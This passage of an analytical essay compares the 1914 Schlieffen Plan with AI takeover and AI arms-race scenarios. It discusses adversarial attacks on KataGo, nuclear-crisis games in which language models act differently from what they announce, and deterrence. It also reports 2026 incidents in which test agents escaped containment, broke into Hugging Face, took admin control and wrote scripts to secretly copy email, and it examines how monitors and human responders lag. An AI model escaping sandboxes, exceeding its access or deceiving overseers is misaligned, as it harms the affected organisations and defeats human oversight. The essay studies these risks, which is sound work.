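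Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they improved KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. An attacker from the last round won 42% of games even when the defender searched about 65,000 positions a move. In the second, they built a Go program around a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from the kind KataGo uses. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

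Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network and cut the known attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the result does not show how their program would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a known attack takes few resources, and suggested that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program secure. So far, the defences have made the weakness harder to exploit but have not removed it.

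Sceptics see this as good evidence that a system with superhuman average skill can still make a mistake an amateur would avoid. Weisiger thinks an artificial general would likewise have blind spots of its own. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo has this fault because it learned by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake, so training doesn't correct it, even over millions of games. An AI that rehearsed a takeover against copies of itself could have the same problem, and running more copies would not solve it.

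A defender can reply that finding the fault took more than good play. Wang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the AI, could query it as often as they liked, and ran a vast number of practice games, each with a clear winner. People facing a takeover might get only one attempt, against an AI that kept learning. The AI could even practise against them, because governments often follow published procedures that change slowly. It could search an emergency plan or a chain of command for a weakness like the ring.

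The need for access weakens the sceptics' case less than it may seem, because AI companies have this kind of access to their own systems. They can freeze a model and query it as often as they like before they release it. But they have no practice game that resembles a takeover closely enough for the results to carry over. They would also lose access if a copy of an AI escaped and kept learning elsewhere, although the attack on KataGo also worked on programs the attackers had never studied.

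The Go results show that a system can be far better than people and still have simple faults. They can't show how many such faults a superintelligence would have, or whether people would find one in time. A general AI might also notice after a few losses that something was wrong and change its play, which KataGo could not do.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

War is less like Go than like a crisis in which each side has to guess what the other intends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models, all since surpassed, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.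 Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

Some of the games support the defenders. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, and its opponents came to trust it. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it often went further than it had announced. It won all six of its no-deadline games against the other two models. In those games, its predictions of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points, on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

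GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, because it became far more aggressive as time ran out. The other models had learned to expect restraint from it. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Kluck had made a similar mistake outside Paris, where he thought he was chasing a beaten enemy.

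In two games, Gemini mentioned GPT-5.2's habit of making threats it did not carry out, just before losing to it. In the first of these described here, Gemini also wrote that the habit might hide a real strike, yet it forecast only another threat. Payne treats both games as failures of prediction, but the first is a less clear case. GPT-5.2 had apparently chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war, so Gemini's forecast was closer to GPT-5.2's choice than the result suggests. In the other game, Gemini forecast a large conventional attack, and GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one.

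The models could also describe their own weaknesses without correcting them. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a minimal one.

Earlier studies had similar results. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were considerably more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models also did not adjust their play when the descriptions of the other people in the game changed.

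Payne's games don't show how an AI would behave if it had something to lose. The models had only the information the game gave them, and nobody had trained them to win. Payne ran few games of each kind and acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. But the games do show that a system can identify a danger and still leave it out of its forecast, and nobody knows whether better models will stop doing this.

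### Knowing the odds

A planner who overrates its chances will choose bad plans even if it reasons well about everything else. Suppose a plan has four stages and each really has an 85% chance of working, so the whole plan has a 52% chance. A planner who estimates 95% for each stage will give the whole plan an 81% chance.

In 2025 Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested for this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models to estimate their chance of completing programming tasks and, in one experiment, to decide whether to accept jobs that carried a penalty for failure. Every model they tested was overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through longer tasks. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing tasks they could do from those they couldn't, though Anthropic's models improved from one version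 to the next. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

Some of the models became less overconfident after seeing themselves fail, which suggests that practice could correct much of the problem. But an AI that had learned to judge its chances at programming from thousands of attempts could still have no record of how often takeovers succeed. The tests are also a limited guide to a superintelligence, because the trend from one model version to the next was mixed and the tests used only tasks that people can mark right or wrong.

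AI systems have done better at forecasting public events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, most of them human. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing comparison called ForecastBench, which scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101, while a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that the models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the beginning of 2028.

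An AI that matched or surpassed the best human forecasters would be a better planner than Moltke, but its Brier score would not be zero. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this will score 0.09 on average, and the event will still happen one time in ten.

Tournament questions are also easier to forecast than war because they mostly concern things like elections, prices and official statistics, where few of the people who decide the outcome know or care what a particular entrant has predicted. The French in 1914, by contrast, had every reason to do what the Germans did not expect. An AI could forecast elections better than anyone and still be poor at predicting people who had discovered it and were trying to surprise it.

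## The view that governments are the closer match to the planners of 1914

Sceptics and defenders argue over whether the forecasters or the AI itself resemble the German General Staff. On a third view, the closer match is a government that expects AI to bring a quick victory or feels it must strike before a rival's AI is ready. The Brookings commentary that cites the Schlieffen Plan fits this view because it warns states against trusting in a quick win. Most other writers who share this worry are thinking of an AI race between the United States and China and do not mention 1914.

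### A lead of months and a threat of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could be decisive. He compared such a lead to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Whether months would be enough depends on how much AI speeds up research. At ten times the ordinary pace, a country would need a two-year head start to get twenty years ahead. At the pace *AI 2027* gives for the autumn of 2027, a year's progress every week, it would need about five months. But that is the pace of progress in algorithms. Factories would still have to build the weapons, and soldiers would have to learn to use them. Weisiger expects the gains from being first to be small.

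Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety reasons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up part of it, if necessary, to spend more time making its AI safe. They object that he seems to assume China would let this happen without starting a war, and would then either accept American terms or lose a conflict that did only bearable damage to the United States. This is the same assumption of a passive opponent, applied to a government with nuclear weapons.

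Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start instead from how rivals would react. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. The proposal is meant to deter such bids, so if it works, no state has to attack.

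*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it will therefore resort to sabotage, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The last claim most resembles German thinking in July 1914, when Germany hoped that Russia would back down but Russia mobilised.

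*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. It is also unclear when to attack. In 1914 a general mobilisation was hard to miss because governments had to call up reservists by public notice. An AI project might pass the dangerous point with no outward sign, so a government that relied on sabotage could easily attack a harmless project or wait too long.

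### How fear shortens a crisis

A false belief that the first move is decisive can still shorten a crisis, because leaders act on it. Suppose two states in a crisis each expect to lose 20 units by striking first, 100 by being struck first and nothing if there is peace. Each would do better to strike if it saw more than a 20% chance that the other was about to. If each expected to lose only 30 by being struck first, that chance would have to be above about 67%. If each side's estimate of the chance starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a day, diplomats have two days in the first case and almost a week in the second. The estimates would probably rise faster in the first case, because each side knows the other is making the same calculation.

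On 31 July 1914 Joffre, the head of the French army, told his government that each day it delayed calling up reservists would mean giving up fifteen to twenty kilometres of territory at the start of the war. The government ordered mobilisation the next afternoon.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects AI to create similar pressure. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he warns that a government could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival was close to an AI that could cancel out its nuclear deterrent. He notes that the Cold War powers had years to work out doctrines and build trust, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another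 so quickly that the fighting gets out of control before any leader understands it.

Brundage calls the first danger pre-emptive war. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, uses that term only for an attack launched just before the enemy's own. He calls a war preventive when a state fights now because it expects fighting later to be worse. Most of the AI cases are preventive. Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AI matter more for peace than how fast it is actually advancing. Brundage himself overestimated the pace of progress, since he thought AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025.

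The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, agrees that uncertainty causes miscalculation but draws the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous one, so quick progress that everyone can observe might be safer. Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's test results and the scale of one another's training, but a government that expects a few months' lead to be decisive has a strong reason to hide both.

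### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts the belief that drives all this. He argues in his chapter that AGI would not let a country safely conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy all of those weapons at once or stop every one the defender used.

To destroy a defender's nuclear weapons, an attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, using thousands of parts and procedures that nobody could test together beforehand. If the defender had 200 weapons and each had a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13% (0.99<sup>200</sup>). At 99.9% each, it would rise to 82%, still leaving a nearly one in five chance of losing a city. These figures assume that each weapon's fate is independent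 of the others, but a single flaw in the defender's command system might disable many at once. Fearon replies that a worried state can cut such systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, and that the disruption would usually be temporary.

He thinks a perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve. The defender could use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or avoid missiles altogether, such as by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them. He concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these measures, but thinks there is no policy left to discuss if we let ourselves imagine any power at all.

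According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

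This is a large difference from 1914, when Moltke could lose his gamble on the Marne without losing Berlin the same day. In the crisis described above, if a state expected retaliation and so put its loss from striking first at 90 instead of 20, it would do better to wait unless it was 90% sure of being attacked. The more confident states are that a first strike would bring retaliation, the more time diplomats have.

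Rendall and colleagues are less sure that Fearon is right about superintelligence. They suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show which of Fearon's obstacles would fail. They argue more convincingly that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees, since he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear and the risky things states might do to protect their weapons.

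Fearon writes about AGI as a tool that a government controls. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own, so his argument is little reassurance about an AI takeover. An AI with no cities to lose might not fear retaliation.

### The odds of a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid AI progress, identify variables that make states more or less likely to start a preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version reaches the same conclusion.

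A state without AGI has more to fear, which may make the second finding surprising, but it would have to start a war over a forecast, against a rival that may be no weaker than itself. A state with AGI would know more about what AGI could do and might expect to win with few losses.

The United States was in roughly that position with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not attack, though some officers wanted to. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if given the order.

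Critics of AI race thinking sometimes compare it with the views of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first atomic bombs and founded game theory. Around 1950 he reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The quote comes from his obituary in *Life* magazine in February 1957, so he could neither confirm nor correct it, and it may have been a joke or an exaggeration. He was certainly a hawk. In a 1951 letter he said he expected total war with the Soviet Union and wanted the United States to arm as fast as it could. But this doesn't mean he wanted to start a war, and he spent much of his last years working on long-range missiles that could deter an attack.

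The remark, if he made it, depends on believing that war is certain and that the first blow will settle it. Someone who believes both has no reason to wait until five o'clock. The war he expected did not come, which counts against his certainty, though a likely war may still not happen. The comparison also fits some AI writers better than others. Aschenbrenner recommended a race, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended a threat, and neither proposed an attack without warning.

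Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival's AI. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

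Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that states will attack data centres once a war has begun, but not that they would start a war to stop an AI.

### Staffs and rivals, but no weapon yet

Governments resemble the General Staff in ways that a misaligned AI may not. They have military planners whose careers and budgets depend on particular threats, and rivals who watch what they do. Some also face something like the pressure to mobilise first, because data centres and chip factories take years to build and a country that starts late can't easily catch up.

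Apart from nuclear weapons, the largest difference from 1914 is that superintelligence does not exist. Schlieffen had too few corps, but he knew what a corps could do and how many trains it needed. Nobody can plan the use of a superintelligence in that detail, and Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a strategy rather than a campaign plan. The lack of a working weapon makes a surprise attack less likely for now, but it also means that leaders have no trials or past wars to correct an exaggerated idea of what AI could do.

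It is also unclear whether both sides are racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and that American actors have promoted most of the talk of a race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and copy, in which case sabotaging American work would only slow what it hoped to copy. In 1914, by contrast, the general staffs knew that their rivals had war plans. But Rendall and colleagues think American talk could push China into racing, which would make the comparison fit better.

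### Whether warnings of takeover make war more likely

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws on RAND's work on preventive attack in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He warns that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, telling them about it might cause the conflict that everyone wants to avoid.

There is some evidence that warnings can encourage aggressive plans. Aschenbrenner used the danger of losing control as an argument for getting ahead. Yudkowsky went further in a March 2023 article for *Time*, calling for an international ban on large training runs and saying governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He wanted the strikes to enforce an agreement, and Brundage similarly distinguishes punishing the breach of a known rule from attacking because no rule exists. A government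 whose data centre was bombed might not see the difference, especially if it had never signed the agreement.

Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but he still feared losing a race with China. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

That fear is older than the current warnings. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leading nation in AI would rule the world, and reports that this view was already common in national capitals. Putin was talking about states, not about an AI that escapes human control. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Governments can therefore find reasons to race that don't depend on warnings about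 AI takeover.

The argument that warnings restrain governments rests mainly on their shared interest in keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues add loss of control to the two older dangers of an arms race, defeat and war. Like a nuclear war, it would be a disaster for both sides, whichever was ahead. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear arms. The agreement was a real but narrow step, and it does not show that fear of takeover has slowed anyone down.

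The warning may restrain a leader only if he doesn't think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI. Suppose racing would cut the chance of a rival's victory from 50% to 30% but raise the chance of losing control from 5% to 20%. A leader who counts loss of control as a loss of 100 and a rival's victory as a loss of 90 would expect to lose 50 by going slowly and 47 by racing, so he would race. If he counted the rival's victory as a loss of 50, his expected losses would be 30 and 35, and he would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues fear the first kind of leader, whom they compare to the Cold War hawks who said "Better dead than Red". They think he might accept a risk of more than 10% that humanity loses control.

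The usual warning therefore gives leaders both a reason to wait (nobody can yet control a superintelligence) and a reason to hurry (whoever builds one first will rule the world). Fearon's argument weakens only the second claim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a policy that depends on neither claim, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. A state has less need to attack first if it expects to survive a rival building superintelligence before it does.

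## Whether people would notice an attack and respond in time

Assuming that victims will be passive does an attacker no harm if they would respond too late anyway. They respond too late if their response time is longer than the warning time. Both times start at the first sign of the attack that somebody could have noticed, even if nobody did. The warning time ends at the point of no return, after which nothing people do can change the outcome. The response time ends when people have an effective defence, and it includes the time they need to detect the attack, attribute it to an attacker, decide what to do and do it.

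### The intervals in 1914

German troops entered Belgium on 4 August 1914. Their schedule gave them 37 days, until 10 September, to defeat France. The French and British counterattacked on 6 September, after 33 days. In the first 21 days, the French commander, Joffre, lost the battles on the frontier, saw where the main German attack was coming and ordered a new army formed in the west. The French and British spent the other 12 days moving troops and turning round to attack. They spent no time identifying the attacker, because the invading troops wore German uniforms.

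Without railways, Joffre would have been late, because the corps from the southeast would have needed about two weeks to walk. The four-day margin is rough, though, because 10 September was a German target and the French might have avoided encirclement for longer even without a counter-attack.

A weak early response can delay an attack long enough for people to prepare a strong one. Suppose an attack would reach the point of no return in 20 days and people need 30 to prepare a full defence. On day 5 they cut off some of the attacker's computers, which halves the speed of the attack. The remaining 15 days of work now take 30, so the attack would not reach the point of no return until day 35, five days after the full defence is ready. Anyone who compares the attack only with the best possible defence will therefore underestimate people's ability to defend themselves.

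### Fast thinking and slow building

AI could take away the advantage that railways gave the French. An attack through computer networks can reach the other side of the world in under a second, while the defenders have to wake colleagues, hold meetings and consult lawyers. If a takeover needed only thought and a network connection, the defenders might have a few minutes' warning.

Physical work would slow the attacker down. If a project takes people 180 days, half of it planning and half building, an AI that plans fifty times as fast, roughly the speed of the Agent-4 copies in *AI 2027*, would cut the planning to under two days, but the whole project would still take about 92. Even infinitely fast thinking would save less than two more days. Concrete has to set, cell cultures have to grow, and a container ship needs about two weeks to cross the Pacific. An AI might redesign the work to avoid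 some of these delays, or do many jobs at once, but thinking faster would not shorten the jobs that remain.

The most detailed study of what an AI would have to do physically comes from RAND, the American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and considered three ways it might do so.

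They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third method, releasing a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The hypothesis therefore failed for pathogens and gases, although Vermeer thinks causing extinction with either would be immensely difficult.

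People would have much more time to respond to the gas than to a disease. At ten million tonnes a year, 300 million tonnes of gas would take thirty years to make. An industry the size of today's plastics industry could make it in less than a year, but it would be hard to overlook. A disease could spread widely before anyone recognised it as an attack. Vermeer's team also found that the AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support.

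Extinction is harder to achieve than takeover. An AI could gain lasting control while billions of people were still alive, so the difficulty of killing the last few thousand is weak evidence about how much warning people would get before a takeover. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a similar point, that the AI has no need to hurry once people have lost control.

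A slow build-up helps people only if somebody recognises it as preparation for an attack. A factory that makes robots for sale looks much like one that makes them for an attack. In *AI 2027*, most of the slow work is finished before anything looks like an attack.

### Four incidents in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got into systems they were not supposed to use. These incidents provide some measurements of how quickly people responded.

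| Act | Detection | Attribution | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July: agents in an OpenAI test break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and discloses it on 16 July | OpenAI finds the link to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face ends the attack two days after detecting it; OpenAI stops the tests on 20 July and the main model on 25 July |
| 18 June: incident at a Medicare portal | – | – | The government hears of it on 10 September, 12 weeks later |
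| From April: Anthropic's models gain access to three organisations during tests | By 30 July | Anthropic identifies its own models | Anthropic discloses the breaches on 30 July |
| 20 September: an OpenAI research model reaches the internet during training | By 25 September | The company's own training run | OpenAI stops the run, pauses other training by 25 September and resumes on 1 October |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it grew out of OpenAI's test of how well two of its models could hack with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to the company's technical report, the models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold solutions to the test.

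OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

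Counting from 27 June, OpenAI took 23 days to find evidence that its agents had attacked another company, and the attack had ended after 16 days. Hugging Face did much better. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an openly available Chinese AI model. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was when it ended the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

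A victim can therefore sometimes defend itself without knowing who attacked it, but the attacker can still attack others. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control over part of the company's own research systems. They set off an alarm that day, which finally led OpenAI to find out who had attacked Hugging Face.

Even then, the two companies made the connection partly by chance. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Each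 held part of the evidence and was willing to share it, but an AI that controlled either company's email might have prevented them from doing so.

Acting on the discovery took even longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down another version on 29 July. The last shutdown came ten days after the alarm, even though the company had full legal authority over the models.

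The staff who let the June test continue were not necessarily careless. Suppose that one test run in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 99% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs it will flag about ten dangerous ones and ten thousand harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise that to about one in eleven, but it would take time. Staff would get little done if they stopped everything at each alarm, but if they learn to ignore alarms, they may ignore a real one.

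In the case involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, the news took twelve weeks to reach the government, which could not decide anything until then. The breaches at Anthropic took even longer to become public. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reported in July 2026 that the tests went back to April. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that, in some of that summer's incidents, the models had been told they were working in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open.

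None of these incidents was an attempt to seize power. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a by-product of agents trying to solve a test, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide from real defenders. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would try not to set off alarms, so people might take longer to detect it. But staff who suspected a takeover would probably act faster than staff who thought a test had got out of hand. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe. Detection and response could therefore be faster or slower in a takeover attempt than in the incidents in the table. The times in the table also come mostly from the companies themselves, and only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

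AI agents may take unauthorised action fairly often in tests. In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents did so on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% (reported in Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further, saying in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. The article also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of some agents in its test systems for several days before regaining it, which is still a long way from humanity losing control for good.

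### Pauses and inquiries

People responded to these incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it stopped the run in which a research model had reached the internet, although TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. It then paused training of its most capable models. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the security improvements OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient.

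Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's September pause ended six days after the company announced it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. A six-day pause sacrifices little progress at today's pace, but at the pace *AI 2027* expects for the autumn of 2027, it would sacrifice about ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms. A company willing to pause now might be far less willing then, with a rival close behind.

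Governments did less. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI warned several federal agencies about its agents' behaviour on their websites over the summer. In one case, agents had collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

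Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

OpenAI disclosed another incident on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, and somebody noticed the scripts before any harm followed. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

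These responses are evidence against any forecast in which people ignore an alarming incident. They are weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, in which people react at first and then decide to continue. The actual pauses were voluntary, and the company that imposed them decided when to end them.

### Attack and defence on computer networks

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker on land needs about three times as many troops as the defender. On computer networks, many experts, though not all, believe that the attacker has the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's, and 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict, and considered how better AI might affect each.

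Several of the arguments bear on whether defenders would notice an attack and respond in time. Attackers choose when to strike and need only one success, while defenders have more bureaucracy to get through. But attacks take time, and defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can build them to recover from damage. Lohn lists 44 ways AI might affect the contest between attackers and defenders. He concludes that no single answer covers them all, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

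The attack on Hugging Face fits both sides of this list. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software meant to contain them, and they shared what they learned. Hugging Face then used AI to stop them fairly quickly. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of security, because a clever enough agent may find a mistake in any one of them.

Defenders who find a flaw first must also release a repair and get it installed. When OpenAI's agents tested its new security in September, they found a weakness in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so people went on using the old software for months. Even if defenders find bugs before attackers do, as Buterin hopes, their protection depends on how fast they release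 and install repairs, which a better bug-finder would not necessarily change.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences of this kind, if they worked against a superintelligence, would protect people from a state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, as well as from misaligned AI. The essay discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic that engineers could protect critical infrastructure in this way.

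### Deciding without knowing who attacked

After an attack is detected, someone has to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior advisers of an American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems disrupts the country and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

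For the first half of each exercise, the players did not know who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for war and perhaps move forces towards Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Doing both would be very hard. A government in this position can wait for better evidence and lose time, or act on a guess and perhaps drive away a country whose help it needs.

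The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they doubted the government could shut down dangerous machines selectively, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They said the United States had no plan for either. Many thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible.

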